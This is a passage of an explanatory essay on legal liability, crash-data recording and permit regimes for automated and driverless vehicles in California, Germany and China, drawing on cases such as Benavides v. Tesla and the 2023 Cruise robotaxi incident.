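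A recall can also help an injured person. In May 2026 Waymo notified the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a recall covering up to 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes another recall a month later, covering up to 3,871 vehicles. Someone hurt in a construction zone could start from a fault the company had reported itself, but would still have to connect it to the crash.

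These letters list the recalled product as Waymo's "5th Generation ADS", and the May letter also lists the sixth generation. They treat Waymo as the manufacturer of the driving system, separate from the carmaker that built the body. This weakens the argument that a robotaxi company supplies rides and not a product, although a federal recall does not bind a California court on that point.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

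American juries have already divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the end of a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

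Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver and should have been watching. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. McGee accepted that he was at fault and settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car of the time would have prevented it.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, done too little to monitor their attention, and encouraged them to trust it too much. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the risks. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

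The jury assessed the compensatory damages at 129 million dollars. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was:

129 million × 0.33 = about 42.6 million dollars

The jury added 200 million dollars in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about 243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so any further challenge would go to the federal appeals court.

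More than four-fifths of the award was punitive, so the total is a poor guide to what a manufacturer would normally owe for a crash. The finding that Tesla was 33 percent at fault is more informative, because its customer had broken the most basic duty of a Level 2 driver and the jury still thought the company should have designed for people who do that. A court in Germany or China could reach a similar view about a defect while awarding far less.

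But *Benavides* is a single verdict. In 2023, Tesla won two Californian jury trials over Autopilot crashes, in which the jurors were not persuaded that the system was to blame. Juries also don't give detailed reasons for the percentages they assign, so nobody can tell from *Benavides* how the split would change if McGee had been using a Level 3 system that allowed him to look away. His share should presumably be much smaller.

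### Manufacturers that promised to pay

Some carmakers have offered to take responsibility without waiting for a court ruling. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, years before it had such a car to sell.

When Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for motorway traffic, in 2022, the press widely reported that the company would be liable for any crash while the system was driving. Mercedes itself described a narrower promise, saying it would stand behind the product if the customer used it as the manual required and the system failed to perform as designed. The promise did not cover a driver who ignored a request to take over.

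Product liability law would have required roughly the same of Mercedes anyway. By making the promise, Mercedes did tell buyers that it did not intend to blame them for using the system properly, which is of some use to someone deciding whether to read at the wheel. The promise could not protect them from the police, and in Germany the injured person would still have claimed from the keeper's insurer.

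In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD went further, but for a much less dangerous activity, automated parking. It promised to cover the losses if a car sold in China with its God's Eye system had an accident while parking itself. The owner does not have to prove a defect. The owner contacts BYD's after-sales service instead of making an insurance claim, so the next year's premium does not rise.

Parking is a clever place for BYD to begin because cars move slowly, most accidents damage a bumper or a wall, and the company can learn from every claim. It has made no comparable open-ended promise for motorway driving, where one crash could cost more than thousands of scraped doors.

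A public promise also leaves an injured stranger in a weak position. The owner may be able to enforce it as part of the purchase, but a pedestrian usually has no contract with the carmaker, and the company decides at first whether the conditions were met. It can also stop making the promise for future cars, just as Mercedes gave up the Level 3 system itself in 2026. Compulsory insurance that lets a pedestrian claim directly from the insurer protects them far better than such a promise.

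### Should the manufacturer pay for every crash?

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, law professors at Virginia and Stanford, proposed a compulsory version in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Their system, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, would make manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for all bodily injuries that arise from the vehicles' operation. Victims would claim from a fund financed by levies on the manufacturers, without having to show a defect. The scheme would replace lawsuits over these injuries and start only once such vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road.

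Their model is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. They argue that car accident law consists mostly of rules about careless drivers, which lose their purpose when nobody drives. Product liability could replace those rules, but it would turn ordinary crashes into expensive disputes about software. The manufacturer designs the system, collects the data and can change the whole fleet, so it is best placed to decide which improvements are worth making.

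A small example shows why full responsibility might produce better decisions than liability for defects. Suppose an improvement would cost a manufacturer 3 million euros and prevent injuries worth 4 million. If it pays for all injuries, it saves 4 million by spending 3 million, so it makes the improvement. If victims can prove a defect in only half the cases, it saves just 2 million and has a financial reason to leave the software alone. In general, the manufacturer gains from an improvement if

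share of the harm it pays for × harm prevented > cost of the improvement

Reputation and regulators also put pressure on manufacturers, so the real difference is probably smaller than this. The result depends on how the levies work, too. If each company pays according to its sales, it gains little from having fewer crashes than its competitors. To reward safer companies, levies would have to reflect each company's accident record.

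Critics worry that such a rule would penalise the safer technology. When ordinary cars crash, drivers and their insurers pay, and the manufacturer pays almost nothing. The maker of an automated car that crashed half as often would pay for all its crashes and have to charge more for the car. Suppose an ordinary car causes injuries costing 600 euros a year and an automated one 300. Over 12 years, the manufacturer would have to add 3,600 euros to the automated car's price, while the buyer would save 7,200 in insurance. The buyer would come out ahead, but would notice only if they considered premiums as well as the price. The manufacturer could avoid raising the price by charging per kilometre instead, which would also stop people who drive little from subsidising taxis.

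Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks existing law can resolve most questions about manufacturers' liability. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he argues that the law should treat a manufacturer as having met its duty if testing shows that its system is at least twice as safe as ordinary cars and it warns buyers about the remaining risk. The manufacturer would still be liable if the system malfunctioned. Companies would know in advance what standard they had to meet, and would not have to compensate everyone their cars injured.

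Under Geistfeld's rule, someone injured by a properly working system might get nothing in California. In Germany the keeper's insurer pays her, so the rule would affect only who bears the cost afterwards. Abraham and Rabin's proposal is therefore more attractive where keepers are not strictly liable than in Germany, where easier recourse against the manufacturer could achieve much of the same result.

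Full manufacturer responsibility also means that owners pay less for their own carelessness. An owner who leaves a camera dirty or postpones an update raises the risk, but the manufacturer pays. The manufacturer could address this by programming the system not to start until the camera is clean.

Holding a manufacturer responsible is harder once it has gone out of business. Cruise stopped running robotaxis within about a year of losing its permit, but its owner, General Motors, could meet any remaining claims. A start-up might leave thousands of privately owned cars on the road with nobody to update them or pay for their crashes. Abraham and Rabin's fund could compensate the victims, but the surviving manufacturers would have to finance it, including those that had built safer cars.

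## Vehicle records and the burden of proof

Anyone who wants a manufacturer to answer for its driving system usually has to show first that the system was driving. In Germany, the cap on damages doubles only if an automated driving function caused the harm, and a Level 3 driver who was reading a message needs to show that the system was on. Bystanders can seldom help, because most cars look the same from the pavement whether or not the system is driving. Shenzhen is an exception, because Article 36 of the Municipal People's Congress's regulations requires an external light that stays on while the system drives. In October 2026, China's industry ministry proposed blue-green lamps nationwide for the same purpose, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Without such a light, everyone depends on the car's records to show whether the system was driving.

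It also matters when the recorder logs the driving mode. Liu Xi of National Business Daily (2026) reports that in crashes of Level 2 cars, the assistance commonly switches off about a second before impact, suddenly leaving the driver in charge. A recorder that stored only the mode at impact would show a human in control, which would be accurate but misleading, since people need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Pony.ai's test car, which had a higher level of automation, raised much the same problem when it crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The US regulator NHTSA avoids the problem by requiring companies to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

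### What the recorder keeps

| Rule | What the car must record | Period covered | How long the data last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, Article 37 | Position, operating status, driving mode, and video from inside and outside the car | At least 90 seconds before an accident or failure | At least 30 days |
| Germany, Level 3 (section 63a) | Place and time of each change of control, request to take over and malfunction | The moment of each event | Six months, or three years after a crash |
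| California, Vehicle Code section 38750 | Sensor data from the driving system | At least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years after the collision |

The data recorded under section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act allow a court to establish whether the driver or the automated system was in control, but reveal little about why the car crashed. Section 63a also does not name the person who must keep the data. Section 63b leaves that to an ordinance.

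Shenzhen's recorder is much more useful for that second question. At 50 kilometres per hour, 90 seconds covers 1.25 kilometres, enough to include a takeover request and the driver's response. The interior video can show whether the driver was watching. It would not show a longer habit of inattention, which the Tempe police could assess in Rafaela Vasquez's case by measuring how often she looked down over 22 minutes.

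The 30-day minimum is so short that a cyclist who spends six weeks in hospital may come out to find that the recorder has overwritten the data from her crash. If the car had no driver, Article 52 requires its owner and manager to save information about the accident, with no stated end date, but the article contains no such duty for a car with a driver.

Shenzhen and California both require records covering a set period before a crash, but neither sets a minimum recording period afterwards. This usually makes little difference because the car has stopped, but it would matter a great deal if the car moved off again with someone underneath.

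For Level 4 cars, section 1g of the German act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data. They include the car's position and speed, when the driving function went on and off, the software version, the quality of the radio link, and every command sent from outside. The keeper must store them whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss occurs, the car swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or its operation is disrupted. A victim who blames the supervisor can therefore find out which manoeuvres the supervisor approved and when. But the list does not mention camera images, so the data may not show what the supervisor could see.

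China has also had a mandatory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, since January 2026. The consultation draft provided for two types of recorder and covered what data they store, how investigators retrieve it, how the recorders are protected against tampering, and how they survive a crash. The drafting notes, *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, name the carmaker Geely and the robotaxi company Baidu among the lead drafters. Data from the recorders may be used as evidence against these companies, which is a reason for some caution. But the police ministry's road safety research centre and the national centre for defective products also led the work, and engineers who build the systems know best what a recorder can capture.

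A standard for the equipment does not ensure that companies keep the data. In August 2026, four Chinese ministries and agencies began a year of inspections that include checking whether carmakers keep complete logs for investigating incidents.

### Who may read it

In Germany, at both Level 3 and Level 4, an injured person can request the data from the keeper if she needs them for her claim and the car was involved in the accident. She often won't need them, because the keeper is strictly liable. The records matter more to the keeper's insurer when it tries to recover from the manufacturer. Section 1g requires the manufacturer to equip the car so that the keeper can store the data, which helps the insurer because it does not have to start by asking the manufacturer for the evidence.

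Shenzhen also reduces dependence on any one company's records, by drawing on other sources. A manufacturer can sell its automated cars there only if they connect to a government platform and upload operational safety data. Under Article 55, the authorities can use information from the car, roadside equipment or the platform as an important basis for deciding who was responsible, so a roadside camera may fill a gap in a company's log.

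Under China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law, access to vehicle data would go mainly to the police. Article 98 would let them retrieve a car's data and have a qualified institution examine it if the car crashes while its automated driving function is active. The manufacturer or importer would have to cooperate. But the police may need the data to find out whether the function was active. Article 100 would largely solve this problem by requiring manufacturers to provide data for crash investigations in general.

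Neither article gives the injured person a right to the data. She would receive the police's written finding on the cause of the crash and each party's responsibility. She would also get a copy of any expert report and have three days to request a new examination, which is very little time to find an engineer who can judge whether a manufacturer's log is complete.

California's regulator now has much better access to vehicle records. According to the California State Assembly, companies had to send the DMV crash reports only for cars under testing permits until the 2026 revision extended the duty to every permit. Companies must keep reporting in the federal format even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Those with testing permits must also report hard braking on faster roads, including how the system classified the object it braked for.

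After a notice of noncompliance, the DMV can request data on both the commands the software gave and how the car moved. Comparing the two helps distinguish a bad software decision from a mechanical fault. If the system ordered hard braking and the car barely slowed, the brakes are the first thing to check.

### When the suspect holds the evidence

A victim who sues in China can ask the court to obtain the records. Under Article 11 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes of 7 September 2026, courts may require a manufacturer, seller, operator or anyone else who controls the data to hand over true and complete records of automated or assisted driving. CCTV News (2026) reports that the order must stay "within the necessary scope" for establishing the cause of the crash. A court might therefore order the log of the last two minutes but refuse a request for the whole fleet's training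 data.

Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon Law, explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion guides courts in applying existing law and does not create new law. Under Article 3, a claimant must normally prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 11 therefore helps the claimant obtain evidence but does not shift the burden of proof. Article 97 of the draft traffic law would reverse the burden, but only for traffic violations.

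Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, goes further, telling National Business Daily that whoever holds more of the information should bear more of the burden of proof. He also said carmakers could use the same data to show that a driver ignored a request to take over or used the system where it was not meant to work. His proposal seems right, at least for facts that only the log can establish, because a company whose records would clear it is little harmed by having to produce them.

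Chinese rules of evidence already come close to this. Judges of the Beijing Financial Court used a hypothetical insurance dispute to explain them to Sun Ying of CCTV News (2026). A policy on a Level 2 car covers harm to others up to 2 million yuan, or 4 million if the driving assistance was on. After a crash, the insurer cannot tell from the cloud data whether the assistance was on. The owner refuses to hand over the dashcam video, and the driver, who had borrowed the car, sues for the higher limit.

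The driver would have to prove the accident, the loss and the contract, and offer some initial evidence that the assistance was on. He could then ask the court to order the carmaker to produce the decisive log. If the carmaker refused without good reason, or if the log had gaps or signs of tampering, the court could assume that the missing data were unfavourable to the carmaker. But if the main missing evidence was a dashcam video that the owner or driver could have provided, the claim for the higher limit would fail. The insurer would still owe up to 2 million yuan, because only the increase is in doubt.

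The judges also distinguished between kinds of data. An insurer may generally obtain data on how the car was running. Video of the street should cover only the necessary period, with faces and number plates masked. Recordings from inside the car require separate consent. A carmaker cannot withhold data from the police or a court simply because its ownership is disputed. If a log would reveal confidential algorithms, a third party can inspect it in isolation.

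Missing records also affect how a court divides the damages. When a driver and a carmaker are both liable for a crash under driver assistance, the opinion applies Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which makes each pay according to its share. An Ranran of Yicai (2026) notes that they pay equally if the court can't determine the shares. Suppose the loss is 1 million yuan and a complete log would show that the carmaker was 80 percent responsible. The carmaker would pay 800,000 yuan with the log but 500,000 without it, saving 300,000 yuan unless the court draws the adverse conclusion that the Beijing judges described.

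Other legal systems use similar remedies. A California jury may draw conclusions from a party's wilful suppression of evidence, and a German court may do so when a party deliberately destroys a document. Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

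All these remedies depend on someone knowing that the record exists. In *Benavides*, the Florida case over Tesla's Autopilot, the car uploaded a snapshot of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the data. According to The Washington Post, an expert working for the victims then recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla found its own copy. The company denied hiding it deliberately. Most victims could not afford such an expert, and a court would have no reason to draw a conclusion from a missing file unless someone could show that it had existed.

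### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the light when a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her at almost 19 miles per hour and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

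Cruise had the video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's statements to the press described how the car had braked but did not mention that it then moved again.

Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what the regulators saw at that meeting. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging, but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm found poor judgement and hostility to regulators, but no evidence of a plan to deceive them. Even on this more favourable account, several people from Cruise knew that the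 car had dragged a woman and did not mention it at the meeting.

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and obtained the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without a driver. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

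The penalties came later:

| When | Who received the money | Amount in dollars | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in May 2024 | The pedestrian | 8 to 12 million | Her injuries |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | 112,500 | Incomplete information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | 1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | US federal government, in a criminal case | 500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

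Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than 10 billion dollars since 2016.

### Did withholding the record cost more than the crash?

The direct payments do not support this lesson, though people often draw it from the case. The three penalties for incomplete or false information total about $2.1 million, while the reported settlement with the pedestrian was roughly four to six times as much. Cruise had been losing more than $700 million a quarter before the suspension, so the penalties equaled less than seven hours of its losses.

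The lesson could still be true if Cruise lost its permits because of the missing footage. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The DMV suspended the permits three weeks after it learned of the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. In August it had agreed with Cruise to halve the fleet in response to a series of incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. It might have accepted something similar in October if the company had described the dragging at once.

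But the full video revealed both that Cruise had left something out and that its car could drag a person without detecting her. That danger was a good reason to stop the fleet even if Cruise had been completely open, and the DMV gave both the omission and the danger as grounds for the suspension. The dates alone don't show how much each contributed. The end of the service is even harder to attribute to the withheld footage, because it came 14 months after the crash and General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

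Withholding the record probably sped up the suspension and made it harder to return to service. It is a much less convincing explanation for the whole 10 billion dollars, most of which General Motors had spent before the crash.

The penalties also look too small to discourage the next company. Suppose a log would make a company pay damages *L*, and that if it hides the log and someone finds out, it pays *L* plus a penalty *F*. If it cares only about money, it gains from hiding the log when

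chance of discovery < *L* ÷ (*L* + *F*)

If damages are 10 million dollars and penalties are 2.1 million, a company gains by hiding the log unless the chance of discovery is above about 83 percent. An adverse conclusion in court changes this little, because it mostly makes the company pay what it would have owed with an honest record. But if the company could also lose a permit worth 500 million dollars to it, it gains by hiding the log only when the chance of discovery is below about 2 percent.

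## Permits, staged testing and the power to stop a fleet

A permit gives a company something to lose before its cars have hurt anyone. It also identifies whom the authorities should contact. Under the Shenzhen transport bureau's consultation draft for trials, a company signs a declaration that lists every car's identification number, every test driver's name, the dates and each stretch of road. If a car does not match the declaration, the authorities must end its trial. One company, or a consortium that applied together, stamps the declaration, so nobody has to work out after a crash which of several suppliers was running the test.

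Under Article 56 of the regulations of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, if a company tests cars without approval, the police seize the cars and fine the company between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan.

### California's three steps

Since April 2026, the California DMV has required manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for deployment, which allows a commercial service. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Heavy lorries must cover 500,000, including 100,000 in California. The earlier rules set no minimum mileage.

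According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one, and only three have received permits to deploy without one. The paper contradicts itself on how many deployment permits are still valid.

Fifty thousand miles is nearly four years of driving for an average American, but it proves little about crashes. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. If a system crashes at a constant rate, then

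chance of no crash = e^(−miles driven × crashes per mile)

A system as good as the average driver would get through 50,000 miles without a crash about 90 percent of the time, and one that crashed three times as often would still do so 74 percent of the time. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The mileage rule can therefore expose a system that fails every few thousand miles, but it can't show that a good one is safer than a person.

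### The safety case

Most of the proof therefore has to come from the safety case, a document in which the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its car is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to publish self-assessments, which tend to be general descriptions.

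To make a good safety case, a company has to write down what it is relying on. Uber's engineers in 2018 would have had to explain that their car waited a second before emergency braking and that the safety driver was supposed to respond during that delay. A reviewer could then have asked whether one person, alone in the car for hours, was likely to do so.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants the permit. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Companies objected that California's requirement was too broad and might expose their secrets. The DMV kept it and promised to bind outside reviewers to confidentiality by contract. That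 seems right, because a reviewer who sees only a summary will miss the same things the company missed.

Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The regulations do not define that phrase. This lets the DMV use its judgement about a new technology, but neither companies nor people who want to challenge a decision can know in advance how safe a system must be.

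A permit also covers only what the company described. Seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, require a modified permit and can lead to further mileage and safety-case requirements.

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027, similarly requires a safety file that inspectors review and then check with tests.

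### Restricting a fleet without closing it

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It took away Pony.ai's permit after the company's test car hit a road divider in 2021, and gave it back about a year later on condition that someone sat at the wheel. The DMV was able to halve Cruise's fleet in August 2023 only because Cruise agreed.

The DMV can now order such a cut itself. It can also limit the areas, types of road, weather or hours in which the cars may drive, or require the manufacturer to put a test driver back in the car. The manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

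A regulator whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it, and a company that expects this hesitation has less reason to fix moderate problems. The lighter powers make the threat of action over moderate problems more credible, provided the regulator chooses a restriction that fits the fault.

Halving the fleet works well against blocked streets. It would cut the average wait from 24 minutes to nine in the earlier example of a city-wide signal failure, with 30 cars per assistant and one-minute requests. But if a car may drag a pedestrian after a collision, halving the fleet halves the chances of this happening without making each remaining car any safer, so the whole fleet should stop until the company has corrected the software. Waymo's trouble with construction zones called for a measure between these two. The DMV's freeway ban of November 2026 took the cars off the roads where the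 trouble arose but let the rest of the service continue.

Emergency officials can act faster by sending a manufacturer an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. The manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A car without a working radio link or a clear way out may be unable to leave.

### Germany's two approvals

California asks one company to vouch for both the car and the service. In Germany, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for vehicle approval, and the keeper applies to the competent state authority for approval of the operating area. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires both approvals, along with ordinary registration.

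The split makes sense because the two authorities know different things. The KBA can judge whether a minibus detects pedestrians, while a state authority is better placed to know that one junction floods and that children leaving school crowd another at one o'clock. A bus company can buy an approved vehicle without proving its technology again, and losing one operating area does not affect the same model elsewhere. The split works less well when a problem has two causes. If a minibus keeps stopping at a busy junction, the manufacturer can blame the choice of route and the keeper can blame the minibus.

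Driverless services have been slow to arrive. In 2022 the KBA approved a driverless parking system by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a garage at Stuttgart airport, where the car parks itself after the driver gets out. The system counts as Level 4, but it drives at walking pace in one building. Companies that are still developing a system can apply for a separate testing permit under section 1i. In 2025, MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was testing minibuses in Hamburg, and Deutsche Bahn and its partners were carrying passengers near Frankfurt. Both projects still had safety drivers on board.

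### Beijing: moving the safety officer out of the car

In 2017, Beijing issued China's first rules for road tests. According to Yu and colleagues, Baidu received the city's first test permits soon afterwards, for roads in the southern suburb of Yizhuang. The city opened a demonstration zone there in 2020 and a policy pilot zone in 2021, where companies could charge for rides.

Beijing removed the safety officer from the car more gradually than California does. In 2022 and 2023, companies moved the officer from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and finally to a remote control room. A person in the passenger seat can still stop the car, so the city could learn how the system behaved with an empty driver's seat before allowing cars without a safety officer on board. The city's 2025 regulations turned this practice into a general sequence of road tests, demonstrations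 and pilot operation.

Private Level 3 cars are handled separately, under the national pilot. China Securities Journal (2026) reported that 30 cars made by state-owned BAIC began driving on three named expressways in Beijing on 10 January 2026, with special number plates. Businesses are using them first.

### Shenzhen: one district at a time

Shenzhen's draft trial rules set out the steps in unusual detail. A car needs 30,000 kilometres of ordinary trials before it can test with nobody in the driver's seat, and another 10,000 without a driver before it can take part in driverless demonstrations. A company's first driverless fleet may have at most ten passenger cars or 20 delivery vehicles. The fleet must start on the simplest of four classes of road and pass a review before moving to each harder class. The authorities can move the fleet back to an easier class, suspend it after a crash, or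 end a car's trial if it runs a red light.

The draft makes one condition easier to meet. Greg (2025), in *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*, reports that the old rule required the test car to have no crashes for which it was responsible, while the draft rules out only crashes for which it bore primary or full responsibility. Chinese police can also assign equal responsibility, so a car that was half to blame could still advance. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fleet that drives enough will eventually share the blame for a crash, but the draft sets no limit on the number of such crashes.

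Shenzhen's districts run the commercial pilots. Under Article 17 of the city's regulations, each district writes its own measures and the city government approves them. Pingshan's measures took effect on 11 May 2026, last five years, and cover tests, demonstrations and paid services with an empty driver's seat. The implementing rules, which followed on 28 May, set thresholds for each stage, require extra safeguards on motorways and impose a duty to report crashes. Pingshan also runs a platform that records each car's position and sensor data live, according to Cao Yuanfang of Shenzhen News (2026), whose article is largely promotional. The district treats small delivery vehicles separately from cars, which is sensible because a slow cart with no passengers poses different risks.

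A company that wants to cover all of Shenzhen needs a permit for each district. Pony.ai got separate permits for Bao'an and Nanshan, as Yang Yangteng of Economic Daily (2026) reports. Longhua district has drafted its own measures, under which its industry bureau would receive applications and check the safety declarations. Deciding by district limits the damage if one district judges badly, but a passenger who crosses a district boundary may not know that different rules apply.

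An amendment to the city's regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026 only authorises the city to explore wider trials, according to industry representatives quoted by China's joint platform for refuting internet rumours (2026). Some people online had taken it to mean that robotaxis could now drive everywhere. The city had not yet issued a policy on commercial pilots.

The amendment replaced the rule that a registered Level 4 car must have a driver, who answers for it. The car may now drive without one. While its system is active, the owner and manager pay and face the punishment, even if someone is in the driver's seat. The amendment did not relieve Level 3 drivers of responsibility in this way.

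A cap on the first fleet looks more useful after a failure in Wuhan. On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic there, some with passengers inside, and the police attributed this to a system failure. Careful driving by each car doesn't protect a city against a fault they all share. Under Shenzhen's starting limit, at most ten of a company's passenger cars could have blocked the road. Shanghai's new trial measures, in force since 30 October, require companies to get someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes.

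Article 101 of China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law would give the authorities a new power to order a manufacturer to suspend or end the use of a risky automated driving system anywhere in the country. In October 2026 a deputy industry minister, Xin Guobin, promised to advance the national road pilots "prudently" while speeding up large demonstrations, Xinhua reported, but these two aims will sometimes conflict.

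### Are driverless fleets safer?

According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes to federal regulators in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021 there had been 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals include crashes that other people caused, and without the number of miles driven they cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

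The best evidence concerns Waymo, and Waymo produced much of it. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. They took the human crash rates from police reports in the same four cities and adjusted them for where Waymo drives and for unreported minor crashes. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

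Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a different comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to have 78 and 26. Claims mostly capture crashes for which the insured car was liable, so they are a better measure of fault than the police data, which better measure how often people got hurt.

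Both studies had a sponsor with a great deal at stake. But Waymo has to report its crashes to the government, so outsiders can check its crash counts. The differences are also too large to be explained by a modest error in the human benchmark. The results apply to one company's software on city streets up to January 2025. They do not cover freeways, where the DMV found the hazard that led to its ban.

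Independent work is harder to use. Yu and colleagues cite Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) for reductions of 50 percent in rear-end collisions and 20 percent in side-swipes. That study matched crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of ordinary ones in similar conditions. It can show that automated cars have relatively more trouble at dusk or while turning, but it cannot show how often either kind of car crashes, because it samples crashes rather than miles driven. There appear to be no comparable public figures for Beijing or Shenzhen.

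### What lawmakers learned from the trials

Yu and colleagues favour trying rules locally first, and cite electric bicycles as an example. Provinces such as Jiangsu and Zhejiang tried registration and bans on modification while there was no comprehensive national law.

California is a clear case of a trial shaping a later rule. The DMV improvised the cut in Cruise's fleet, and less than three years later it had written the power to make such cuts into its regulations. The State Assembly's paper notes the resemblance between the two.

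The same revision dropped the disengagement report, which California had required from test fleets for years. Companies had to count each time the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers ranked companies by the results, but a nervous safety driver could make a good system look bad, and a company could improve its score by testing on empty roads. Manufacturers must now report more specific events instead, such as system failures, along with total mileage. Regulators seem to have learned from years of reports that the count was an unreliable measure of performance.

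It is harder to tell what Shenzhen learned from its trials. The city dropped the driver requirement for Level 4 after companies had run cars without drivers in its districts, which suggests that the trials reassured legislators. But officials also wanted to keep up with national policy and the technology, so they might have made the change anyway. Under the draft trial rules, companies report to the city twice a year, and the city reports to three ministries equally often. The draft doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so lawmakers elsewhere may learn only from the news that a pilot has gone badly.

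### Lenient cities and residents who never agreed

Companies can choose where to test, and critics fear that they will choose the place with the least demanding rules. Uber did something close to this in December 2016. It refused to apply for a Californian test permit, and after the DMV revoked its cars' registrations, it moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. One of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there 15 months later.

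Yu and colleagues see competition between cities as an advantage because it encourages them to write rules that help the industry grow. Critics worry about the same incentive. Six cities in the Pearl River Delta, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou, began recognising one another's tests in January 2026. This saves companies from repeating tests needlessly, but the least demanding city could end up setting the standard for all six.

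Strict rules do not necessarily drive companies away. California has some of the strictest in the United States, yet most of the crashes that companies report nationally happen there, so the companies have at least not left. A large, wealthy market can set demanding terms, but smaller places have less bargaining power. A national minimum such as China's 2027 standard protects them better than competition between jurisdictions does.

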